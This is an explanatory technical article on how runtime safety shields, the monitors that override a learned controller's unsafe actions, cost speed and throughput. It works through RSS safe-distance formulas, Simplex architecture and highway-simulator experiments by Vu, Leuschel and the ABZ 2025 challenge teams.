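# The performance cost of runtime safety shields

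## What a runtime safety shield does, and why it usually slows things down

A runtime safety shield is a component that checks a controller's proposed actions while a machine is running and blocks or replaces the ones that would break a safety rule. Engineers use shields in cars, drones, robots and aircraft, mostly where the controller, such as a neural network that drives a car, is too complex for anyone to prove safe beforehand. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the classical definition, in which a shield disables exactly those actions that can force the system into an unsafe state later. Other papers call the same component an enforcer, a safety filter or runtime assurance.

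A runtime safety shield usually reduces performance. In driving, the safe substitute for a risky action is nearly always to brake, so shielded cars tend to crash less and drive more slowly. How much a shield reduces performance depends heavily on the worst case its designers chose to guard against, which they often define with a few numbers in a formula.

### Observe, propose, check, act

In each cycle, a controller reads the sensors and picks an action, which the machine then carries out. A shield checks the action before the machine carries it out. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a shield for a simulated car that makes one or two decisions per second. In each cycle, the car observes its own position and speed and those of the four closest vehicles ahead, up to 200 m away. A neural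 network then proposes one of five actions: speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right. The shield computes the distance the car should keep from the vehicle in front. If the actual gap is shorter, the shield makes the car slow down, whatever the network proposed.

In this example, the network is the underlying controller, and slowing down is the fallback, the action the shield substitutes for one it blocks. The shield's intervention rate is the share of decisions it changes.

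Networks like this one are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward in response. Over many attempts, it learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. A designer can reward speed and subtract points for collisions, but that only discourages collisions. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that even a trained agent making its best decisions is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

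Their survey distinguishes two ways of attaching a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, like the highway shield above, checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-shields are easier to add to an existing controller because they need only its output, whereas a pre-shield needs a controller that can choose from a list of safe actions.

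The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield affects performance. Suppose a network gives "speed up" a 50% preference, "change lane" 40% and "slow down" 10%, and only speeding up is unsafe. A post-shield with a fixed braking fallback slows the car. A pre-shield removes "speed up" from the options, so the car changes lane and loses little or no time. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) make this argument in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They consider plain overwriting too conservative for neural networks that rank several actions. A post-shield can recover some of the loss if it also has access to the ranking and uses the network's second choice.

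A shield has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless now and make a crash unavoidable three steps later. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the standard computation for a world with finitely many states. It first marks the crash states, then marks every state from which the surroundings could push the system into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states are safe, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in them.

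This procedure treats the rest of the world as an opponent. An event that might happen once in a million years counts as much as one that happens daily, so the shield refuses many actions that would in fact have been safe. That is conservatism. Its opposite is permissiveness, the freedom a shield leaves to the controller. (Some shields instead tolerate a small, chosen probability of failure.)

### A simple controller that guards a complex one

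Much of the engineering tradition behind shields goes back to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains a runtime safety shield with a sorting example. One sorting program is slow but proved correct, and another is fast but nobody can verify it. The fast program runs first, and it can rearrange the items but not alter, add or delete any. A quick check then determines whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The answer is always right, and the slow program sets the minimum performance.

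Physical machines are harder to shield, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether a command from the complex, high-performance controller would leave the machine in a state that a simple, trusted backup controller can still handle. If not, the system rejects the command and a monitor switches to the backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the scheme to learned controllers, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each application.

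Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. This limits performance, because the normal controller can't use any ability that would take the aircraft outside those conditions.

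A shield reduces performance more when engineers underestimate what the backup can recover from. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a monitor has to work with an approximation of the states from which the backup can recover. The system is unsafe if this approximation is too large, but if it is too small, the monitor switches to the backup too early and performance suffers. Designers who want to prove that the system is safe choose an approximation that is too small.

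### Why speed is what gets given up

For a car, the states the backup can recover from are those in which the car can still stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour and only two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A shield that waited for a rule violation would act too late, so it has to keep the car out of every state in which a collision is inevitable.

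The braking distance determines where those states begin. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. With $b$ = 5 m/s², it needs 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A car with $D$ metres of clear road must therefore drive no faster than $\sqrt{2bD}$. The shield can enforce this limit only by changing the car's speed, since it cannot move the wall or improve the brakes.

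Braking is also a natural fallback for a ground vehicle because the vehicle can stay stopped in a safe place indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight and may need to circle instead. Designers also choose how long the fallback lasts. Hobbs and colleagues call a shield latched if it keeps control until a separate release condition holds, and unlatched if it hands control back as soon as the danger condition clears. Quick release lets the main controller drive for more of the time, but abrupt switching between controllers can jolt passengers and wear out actuators.

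A car can brake much later and lose hardly any speed. Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars does this by monitoring the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, report that such systems typically act when one to two seconds remain, and show that this can miss dangerous situations. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes by a centimetre per second, so a two-second threshold triggers only once the cars are 2 cm apart. The time to collision is infinite if the speeds are exactly equal. It is also infinite if the follower is slower than the leader but accelerating hard into the gap, a case that *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) aims to cover. In all these cases, the measure does not account for the car ahead suddenly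 braking.

### The safe distance, worked through

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, builds that possibility in. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance as the gap a following car needs in order to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. For two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction, it is

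$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the response time, the delay before the rear car reacts. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during that delay in the worst case, when it is accelerating at its maximum rate $a_{\max}$. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, where $b_{\min}$ is the deceleration it can be relied on to achieve. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping, where $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from it. The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

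Under RSS, once the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake by at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which starts at a safe distance and always follows this rule never hits the car ahead, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits the rule into Sha's scheme, with the driving software as the complex controller, the braking response as the simple one, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when the gap falls below the safe distance.

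Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and every acceleration and braking limit is 5 m/s². With a response time of 1 s, the gap is 20 + 2.5 + 62.5 − 40 = 45 m. With a response time of 0.5 s, it shrinks to 21.25 m. If the designers assume that the car ahead is standing still, the 40 m is no longer subtracted, and the gap for a 1 s response time grows to 85 m.

These gaps determine how much traffic a lane can carry. A 5 m car with a 45 m gap takes up 50 m of road, so at 20 m/s one car passes every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 cars an hour.

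| Assumption at 20 m/s | Safe distance | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Response time 1 s | 45 m | about 1,440 |
| Response time 0.5 s | 21.25 m | about 2,740 |
| Response time 1 s, car ahead treated as standing still | 85 m | about 800 |

All the cars in the table drive at the same speed. In dense traffic, though, a car may have less than 85 m of room and have to slow down. With 45 m of road and the standing-still assumption, the formula allows about 12.4 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

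The standing-still assumption also limits how many cars a lane can carry. When both cars have the same speed and the same limits, the squared speeds in the formula cancel, and the gap reduces to $2v\rho + a\rho^2$, where $a$ is the common limit. The gap then grows only linearly with speed, so faster traffic still means more cars per hour. If the car ahead is treated as stationary, the squared term remains, and flow peaks at 900 cars an hour at just 10 m/s. Above that speed, faster traffic means fewer cars per hour.

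Designers rarely know the true value of $b_{\max}$, because a car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. If the front car in the example could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 5, the safe distance would be 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a low value leaves cases in which the proof fails and a crash can happen, while an unlimited value amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary, which rules out normal traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values.

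Weather makes the choice harder. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with a flat, dry road and concludes that using one worst-case distance for both would produce a car that few people want to use. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small, bounded regions and proving safety for each separately.

### The kinds of cost

Passengers notice lower speed, but a shield can also affect throughput, the number of vehicles or trains that a route carries. The table shows that throughput can nearly double or nearly halve without any change in speed. Measuring a single car on a simulated road won't reveal these changes. A shield can slow traffic much less than a general speed reduction does, because it acts only when something is wrong. Cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h adds about two thirds to everyone's travel time, whether or not they were in danger,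 as the *Vision Zero* paper points out.

A shield can also leave a task unfinished. Safety rules forbid bad events, and a stationary car breaks almost none of them. RSS requires a stopped car to stay put while the gap in front is too short, so a car that wrongly detects an obstacle close ahead may never set off. A needless stop by one vehicle is called a stall, and when several vehicles wait for each other, it is called a deadlock. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a shield cannot easily prevent these failures because there is no definite moment at which a drone still short of its destination has failed to arrive. A shield that forces progress may also interfere with an agent that was about to make progress by itself.

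Refused safe actions are harder to count, because that requires working out what would have happened without the shield. The intervention rate is a poor substitute, since a controller that often proposes unsafe actions raises it even when every refusal is justified. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing shields around the same controller by how often they intervene, how much they change the command, how early they act and how large a set of states they allow. People will accept more false alarms in some settings than in others. A lift door that reopens for no reason, for example, is only a small nuisance.

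Finally, the check takes computing time. Jäger and colleagues found that the monitor on their mobile robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the robot's control cycle. Other shields take longer. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares a conventional shield with a method that repairs the system's safety certificate once for each new obstacle. On one benchmark, 200 runs took 573.2 seconds with the shield and 95.7 with the repair method. The shield's average reward was also slightly lower, at 51.30 against 54.59. The shield repeated its checks and interventions every time it met the same obstacles, so the repair method's advantage is greatest where obstacles stay put.

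Computing time can also reduce road capacity. If a slow check adds a tenth of a second to the response time in the example above, the safe distance rises from 45 to about 50 m. A delay of 4 milliseconds would add only about 20 cm.

### The risk that remains

Residual risk is the chance of an accident that remains with the shield in place. Some of it comes from other people. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from swerving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the car park. RSS is therefore meant to ensure only that the car will not cause an accident.

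Prebet and colleagues proved that their model of a highway car never collides, however long the trip. The proof covers a single straight lane on which nobody reverses. It assumes that the car observes its surroundings at least once in every fixed interval and that its brakes always deliver a minimum force. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem no longer applies to the car. When the researchers compared the model with the simulator supplied for the same case study, the two did not match.

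Sensors are a common weak point. A shield that keeps the system out of every state labelled "collision" still cannot ensure that a camera recognises a lorry. The highway shield of Bombarda and colleagues had one crash in its main tests, with a network deliberately trained to drive dangerously. The car could observe only the four closest vehicles ahead, and while those were in other lanes it missed the one in its own. By the time it observed that vehicle, one decision per second was too slow to prevent the crash. The crash did not recur at two decisions per second, even in 50 additional runs, although the team acknowledges that rare failures may still be possible.

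According to Sha, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the shield's simple controller, which must run on time and keep working through every fault the designers planned for. Hardware and software sometimes fail anyway, and these failures matter more when the shield has to step in often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a system that fails in one out of a hundred dangerous situations could still eliminate about 99% of accidents as a backstop for human drivers, but they consider the same failure rate far too high for a self-driving car.

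## A highway agent that drove 8% slower and crashed far less

In 2024, Fabian Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel put a hand-written shield around a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway, the same one that Bombarda and colleagues used. The car's average speed fell by about 8%, from 23.37 to 21.49 m/s, and the share of test runs that ended without a collision rose from 45.4% to 91.8%. Vu's *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (2025) reprints the experiment and adds new agents and a second shield.

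### The simulated highway

The simulator, highway-env, is free software for training driving agents. In its main task, described in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, an agent drives a car along a multi-lane road among other vehicles. It earns reward for driving fast and keeping right, and loses reward for collisions. Once a second it chooses among the same five actions as the car in Bombarda and colleagues' study. The other vehicles follow fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes.

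Vu and colleagues used a faster-running variant. The Farama Foundation's source code gives this variant three straight lanes, 20 other vehicles and a speed limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h), and ends a run as soon as the agent's car crashes. The agent starts at 25 m/s. The other vehicles start at 70 to 80% of the speed limit, or 21 to 24 m/s, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*. They all start ahead of the agent in random lanes, with roughly one vehicle per 70 m of lane.

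So every run begins with the agent catching up with slower traffic. It can stay at 25 m/s only by overtaking. Otherwise, it soon slows to the speed of the car in front. This partly explains why all the shielded cars ended up at about 21 m/s.

### Two agents and a list of distances

The researchers trained two agents with the same method, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action. The first, Base, used the simulator's default rewards: it lost 1 point for a collision, earned 0.1 points per second for driving in the right-hand lane, and earned up to 0.4 for speed, with the speed reward rising steadily between 20 and 30 m/s. Base drove riskily and crashed in more than half its runs. The second, Higher Penalty, lost 2 points for a collision and earned 0.2 for driving in the right-hand lane.

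Training took about 15 minutes per agent. Neither had a shield during training, so both experienced the consequences of bad driving.

The shield is a short list of conditions under which each action is forbidden:

| Action | Forbidden when |
|---|---|
| Speed up | the vehicle ahead is less than 40 m away |
| Carry on | the vehicle ahead is less than 30 m away |
| Change lane | a vehicle on that side is within 10 m, or 10 to 30 m ahead and slower, or 10 to 20 m behind and faster |
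| Slow down | the vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away and a lane change is allowed |

This is a pre-shield, and the agent takes the permitted action with the highest estimated reward. If the shield forbids speeding up at a gap of 35 m, the car can still keep its current speed or overtake. If no other action is allowed, it slows down.

The thresholds are the same at every speed, and no proof supports them. They are also quite permissive. For a car at 25 m/s behind one at 22 m/s, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 69 m if the response time is one second and every acceleration and braking limit is 5 m/s². Vu does not recommend hand-written shields and suggests computing them from safety guarantees where possible.

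### Slower cars that went further

The researchers ran each agent 1,000 times with the shield and 1,000 times without it, for up to 60 seconds per run. The last row gives crashes per kilometre, calculated from the other figures.

| | Base | Base, shielded | Higher Penalty | Higher Penalty, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 23.37 | 21.49 | 21.14 | 20.95 |
| Crash-free rate | 45.4% | 91.8% | 78.5% | 97.4% |
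| Average run length (s) | 38.9 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Average distance (m) | 876 | 1,213 | 1,117 | 1,238 |
| Runs that kept safety margins throughout | 6.4% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 70.5% |
| Crashes per km | 0.62 | 0.068 | 0.19 | 0.021 |

The shielded Base agent drove more slowly but covered 38% more distance, because it crashed less often and a crash ends the run. Without the shield, runs that ended in a crash lasted about 21 seconds on average. The shield lengthened the average run by 46%, which far outweighed the lost speed.

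The 60-second limit understates the gain because it leaves out any safe driving a car would have done after that. Crashes per kilometre are a better measure. Each failed run contains exactly one crash, so unshielded Base had 546 crashes in about 876 km, or one every 1.6 km. With the shield it had 82 in about 1,213 km, or one every 14.8 km, which is an 89% reduction in crashes per kilometre.

The shield also cut crashes by 89% for Higher Penalty, but it reduced that agent's speed by only 0.9%. The 89% is based on just 26 crashes with the shield, so the true figure could be a few points higher or lower. The shield slowed the reckless agent far more because a reckless driver spends more time going fast at short gaps, where the shield acts.

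The 8% figure probably overstates the loss of speed, because it gives short runs the same weight as long ones. Every run starts at 25 m/s, so a run that ends in an early crash has a high average speed, and unshielded Base had many such runs. Dividing total distance by total time gives 22.6 m/s without the shield and 21.4 m/s with it, a fall of about 5%.

Base's total reward rose by 41% with the shield, from 30.41 to 42.88 points per run. Most of this increase also comes from longer runs. Reward per second fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. By default, the simulator rescales the reward so that even a car driving slowly in the left-hand lane earns two thirds of the maximum each second, as long as it does not crash.

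Shielded agents also spent a smaller share of their driving time in the right-hand lane, where the designers wanted them, though this was a lesser drawback. The share fell from about 82% to 75% for Base and from 89% to 82% for Higher Penalty. Vu notes that shielded agents spent more seconds in that lane, but this was because their runs were longer. They probably moved left more often because the shield didn't let them speed up behind slower cars.

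### Why the shield did better than a harsher penalty

Shielded Base was both faster and safer than unshielded Higher Penalty, averaging 21.49 m/s against 21.14 and crashing about a third as often per kilometre. A designer choosing between the two methods here would not have to trade speed for safety.

This is probably because a penalty changes how an agent drives everywhere, while the shield changes only what it does near other vehicles. Higher Penalty seems to have learned to drive slowly in general. In 23% of its runs, it broke the researchers' rule to drive faster than 20 m/s, compared with 9% for shielded Base. Shielded Base could still accelerate whenever it had 40 m of clear road.

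Higher Penalty also got too close to other cars more often. Shielded Base kept at least 10 m from other vehicles along the road and 2 m to the side in 49.2% of runs, compared with 41.6% for Higher Penalty. Neither agent earned reward for keeping these margins. Training discounted future rewards by 10% per second, so a crash ten seconds away counted for about 39% of an immediate one. A rule that forbids carrying on within 30 m applies whether or not the agent expects a crash.

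Some of the gain came from blocking lane changes rather than from braking. The researchers replayed individual runs to find which decisions led to crashes. In one run, the unshielded agent moved to the centre lane at high speed and could not brake in time behind the vehicle there. When they replayed the run with the shield on, the shield blocked the lane change. They published this scenario and several others on a project page, HHU STUPS Group's *Highway Environment B Model*.

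Vu does not report how often the shield intervened.

### A fallback that could not brake enough

Higher Penalty still crashed in 26 of its 1,000 shielded runs. In nearly all of these, the car was approaching a slower vehicle and the agent had chosen to slow down, as the shield was designed to make it do. But by default the simulator offered only target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so the car could not slow below 20 m/s and ran into any vehicle moving slower than that.

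The shield's rules treat slowing down as safe, but the car couldn't slow below 20 m/s. This minimum also limited how much the shield could slow the car. Base averaged 23.37 m/s without the shield, so a car held at 20 m/s throughout would have been only about 14% slower. The measured slowdown of 8% is more than half of that. If the car could have braked below 20 m/s, the same rules might have reduced its speed more in dense traffic, because it could have slowed to a crawl behind a slow vehicle.

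The researchers tried a minimum speed of 19 m/s, which caused a different problem. The agent sometimes drove more slowly than all the other vehicles. Because they had started ahead of it, they pulled away and left it alone at the back of the highway. It then had no collisions, but it was no longer driving in traffic.

One crash in the 1,000 runs had another cause. The agent and another vehicle moved into the centre lane from opposite outer lanes at the same moment.

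### New agents, a second shield and a deliberately bad driver

For the extended experiment, Vu let both agents choose target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 5 and retrained them. At first they learned to fall behind and drive alone, so he increased the reward for speed. Leuschel wrote a second shield, which replaces the fixed distances with the RSS safe distance. Vu also trained a third agent, called Adversarial, which earned rewards for speeding, changing lanes and crashing.

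| Retrained agent | No shield | Fixed-distance shield | RSS shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: crash-free rate | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Base: average speed (m/s) | 21.00 | 20.83 | 20.80 |
| Higher Penalty: crash-free rate | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher Penalty: average speed (m/s) | 20.66 | 20.59 | 20.56 |
| Adversarial: crash-free rate | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

Retraining raised Base's crash-free rate without a shield from 45.4% to 93.0%. Vu changed the available speeds and the rewards at the same time, so the results don't show which mattered more. The retrained agent was about as safe as the original Base with its shield (0.057 crashes per kilometre against 0.068), but it gave up slightly more speed (21.00 m/s against 21.49).

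The shields then had less to correct and slowed the agents less. The RSS shield slowed Base by about 1% and Higher Penalty by about 0.5%. Although its rules are stricter, both agents drove only 0.03 m/s slower with it than with the fixed-distance shield. Base with the fixed-distance shield was again faster and safer than Higher Penalty without a shield.

A crash-free rate of 100% does not mean zero risk. The 1,000 runs with Base and the RSS shield add up to about 1,246 km, and a car that crashed once every 415 km on average would have about a 5% chance of finishing that distance without a crash. An agent with a 99.9% rate had only one more crash than an agent with a 100% rate. Vu also used replays of crashes in this simulator to help Leuschel improve the RSS shield, so the shield may be better suited to these situations than to others.

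The choice of shield made a real difference for Adversarial, which still crashed in about three quarters of its runs with the fixed distances. Those distances can be too short at high speed. Suppose Adversarial drives at 40 m/s towards a car doing 22 m/s. The fixed-distance shield lets it continue until the gap is 30 m. To lose the extra 18 m/s at 5 m/s², it needs $18^2/(2 \times 5) = 32.4$ m, so it crashes even if it brakes immediately and the other car doesn't brake. At 30 m/s it would need only 6.4 m. The fixed distances were adequate for the first agents largely because those agents couldn't drive much faster than the traffic.

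The RSS shield requires a longer gap at higher speeds and raised Adversarial's crash-free rate to 98.7%. Most of the 13 remaining crashes happened at top speed, when the agent perceived the vehicle ahead too late to brake. A car at 40 m/s needs 160 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s².

Vu reports speeds only for Base and Higher Penalty, so we don't know how much the RSS shield slowed Adversarial, the agent it had to correct most.

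### Would driving slower have been enough?

The shield made Base both slower and safer, so the lower speed might explain the whole safety gain. If so, a lower speed limit would work just as well and be much simpler. Research on human traffic offers a rough test of this explanation.

Road safety researchers often describe the link between speed and crashes with a power law. If the mean speed of traffic changes from $v_0$ to $v_1$, the number of crashes changes from $Y_0$ to

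$$Y_1 = Y_0 \left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is larger for more serious crashes. Nilsson, whose thesis *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004) gives the background to the law, proposed an exponent of 2 for crashes with injuries and 4 for fatal ones. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) combined newer studies of roads where speed limits or enforcement had changed. They arrived at an exponent of 3.9 for injury crashes, from 31 estimates, and 5.5 for deaths, from 18. The latest version of the European Commission's road safety report, *Speed and speeding* (Van den Berghe, van Schagen and colleagues, 2025), still uses their figures.

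With an exponent of 3.9, slowing from 23.37 to 21.49 m/s gives

$$\left(\frac{21.49}{23.37}\right)^{3.9} \approx 0.72$$

which means 28% fewer injury crashes. Elvik and colleagues also fitted an exponential formula, in which each km/h of extra speed raises injury crashes by about 6%. It predicts a reduction of 33%. The simulated car had 89% fewer crashes per kilometre.

Under the power law, cutting crashes by 89% would require an average speed of about 13 m/s, which is 43% slower than unshielded Base. The gap is even wider for Higher Penalty, because a 0.9% slowdown should prevent only 3 or 4% of crashes. On one American road in the meta-analysis, the mean speed of all traffic fell from 81.7 to 72.2 km/h, a larger drop than the shield caused from a similar starting speed, and injury crashes fell by 39%.

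The comparison is imperfect because the exponent of 3.9 is for crashes that injure someone, while the simulator counts every collision. Exponents tend to be lower for minor crashes, so the power law probably overestimates how much the lower speed would reduce collisions. Human drivers also benefit from lower speed in ways a simulated agent does not. Van den Berghe and colleagues point out that a driver's field of vision narrows at high speed and that other road users misjudge how soon a speeding car will reach them.

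The law also describes the mean speed of all traffic, whereas only one car slowed down here. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies of individual drivers and found a relationship of the same shape, perhaps slightly weaker, although those studies did not control for what kind of people the drivers were. A single slow car can also create risks, because larger speed differences lead to more overtaking. A study of motorways around London that Van den Berghe and colleagues cite found 0.3% more crashes for every 1% increase in the variation of speeds. Base stayed close to the speed of the surrounding traffic with and without its shield, so this effect was probably small. At 13 m/s the effect would have been large on a real road, but in the simulator a car that slow would have dropped behind the others and encountered no other cars.

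The best test of whether lower speed alone explains the gain would be to run unshielded Base with its speed capped at 21.49 m/s, but Vu reports no such run. The closest substitute is unshielded Higher Penalty, which drove slightly more slowly than shielded Base and had nearly three times as many crashes per kilometre. That result and the power law make speed alone an unlikely explanation. The timing of the car's slowdowns and the particular lane changes the shield blocked must have mattered more.

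### When the lost speed is worth it

Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on the cost of a crash. In a minute without a crash, shielded Base covers about 113 m less than unshielded Base:

$$(23.37 - 21.49) \times 60 \approx 113 \text{ m}$$

In return, the share of one-minute runs that end in a crash falls from 54.6% to 8.2%, so the shield prevents 0.464 crashes per run. It pays for itself if a crash costs more than

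$$\frac{113}{0.464} \approx 243 \text{ m}$$

of travel, which is about ten seconds of driving. In the simulator a crash costs much more than that. An unshielded run that ended in a crash lost about 39 of its 60 seconds, or roughly 900 m.

The simulation still penalizes crashes very lightly. A crash ends the run and subtracts a point or two from the reward, whether it is a light scrape or a collision at full speed. On a real road, a crash is far worse than losing 243 m of travel, but crashes are also far rarer, and this changes the result.

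Unshielded Base crashes more than 600,000 times as often as a hypothetical driver who has one crash per million kilometres. For that driver, slowing from 23.37 to 21.49 m/s would add about 3.7 seconds per kilometre, or 1,040 hours over a million kilometres. If the shield prevented 90% of the driver's crashes, it would add about 1,155 hours of travel for each crash avoided. This added time is proportional to the distance between crashes, so for a driver with one crash per 1,000 km it would be a little over an hour.

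A driver that good would probably trigger the shield less often and lose less speed. At Higher Penalty's 0.9% slowdown, the added travel time falls to about 132 hours per crash avoided. If an hour of travel time is worth 10 euros, the shield would save money if the average crash cost more than about 1,300 euros, compared with about 11,550 euros at the 8% slowdown.

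## Different safety rules on the same simulated highway

In 2025, ABZ, a conference on mathematically rigorous software design, challenged research teams to build a safety controller for the highway simulator that Vu and colleagues had used. Three teams built shields with very different rules, which had very different effects on performance. In one set of tests, a car covered 0.97 km in 100 seconds without a shield, 0.08 km with the strictest shield, and 1.44 km with another.

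The organisers supplied a written specification and two kinds of trained agent, Base and the deliberately reckless Adversarial, as in Vu's extended experiment. Most tests used a single-lane road, where an agent can only speed up, hold its speed or slow down.

### How much room each rule demands

Bombarda and colleagues wrote four sets of rules:

| Rule set | What the shield orders |
|---|---|
| SuperSafe | Slow down if the gap is shorter than a worst-case safe distance |
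| Slower | Slow down if the gap is shorter than the RSS safe distance at the current speeds |
| Faster | As Slower, but also speed up if the gap is much longer than the safe distance (70% longer, for example) |
| KeepRight | As Faster, but also move one lane to the right whenever that lane is free |

SuperSafe calculates the safe distance as if the car were already at top speed and the vehicle ahead were standing still. The challenge's agents can choose speeds of up to 40 m/s. With a response time of 1 s and the limits of 5 m/s² used earlier, the required gap is

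$$40 + 2.5 + \frac{45^2}{2 \times 5} = 245 \text{ m}$$

With these numbers, SuperSafe makes the car slow down for every vehicle within its 200 m observation range, even if the car is already moving very slowly.

Before the test runs, the team proved that the shield follows its own rules, such as always ordering braking when the gap is too short. They used a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a stated property. The proof doesn't cover how the cars move, so only the test runs show whether the rules prevent collisions.

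Prebet and colleagues started from the movement of the cars and derived their check from a proof that the car never collides. The check compares the points where the two cars would come to rest if both braked, the front car as hard as it can and the rear car with only the force it can rely on. It then adds an allowance for the proposed action. Slowing down needs no allowance. For carrying on, the allowance is $vT$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $T$ is the longest time until its next decision. For speeding up, it is

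$$\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,T^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the car's acceleration and $b$ the braking it can rely on. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $T$ = 1 s and all limits at 5 m/s², the car needs a gap of 20 m to carry on and 45 m to speed up.

The 45 m equals the RSS safe distance from the earlier example, because RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. A car 30 m behind another must therefore brake under Slower, although it could safely carry on. The check by Prebet and colleagues lets it carry on. Both rules assume the same worst case for the car in front, but only this check takes the rear car's proposed action into account.

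The third shield, from *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), requires that the time to collision with any other vehicle never fall below two seconds. Before each decision, the shield updates a model of the surrounding traffic and searches it for ways the proposed action could break this rule. It searches only as far as the next decision, which keeps the check fast. The team chose two seconds because a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings treat it as the boundary for emergency action.

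The table compares the gaps these rules require when both cars drive at 20 m/s.

| Rule | One decision per second | Two decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSafe | 245 m | 201 m |
| Slower | 45 m | 21.25 m |
| Prebet and colleagues, to speed up | 45 m | 21.25 m |
| Prebet and colleagues, to carry on | 20 m | 10 m |
| Time to collision of at least 2 s | no minimum while both cars hold their speed | no minimum while both cars hold their speed |

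### A rule that stopped the car

Bombarda and colleagues tested 24 combinations of agent, road, rule set and decision rate, with 50 runs of up to 100 seconds each. These are the average distances on the single-lane road, in kilometres:

| | Base, 1 decision/s | Base, 2 decisions/s | Adversarial, 1 decision/s | Adversarial, 2 decisions/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
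| SuperSafe | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Slower | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| Faster | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Base never crashed on this road, with or without a shield. At one decision per second, SuperSafe reduced its distance by 92% and Slower by 8%, with no measured gain in safety. Fifty crash-free runs can't rule out a crash rate of a few per cent, so the shields may have prevented crashes too rare to show up, but SuperSafe's loss of distance is out of proportion to a risk that small.

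SuperSafe and the Base agent together brought the car to a stop. SuperSafe braked until the vehicle ahead had driven out of view. The shield then became inactive because it had no gap to check, but Base tends to slow down when it observes no vehicle ahead, and it continues until the car stands still.

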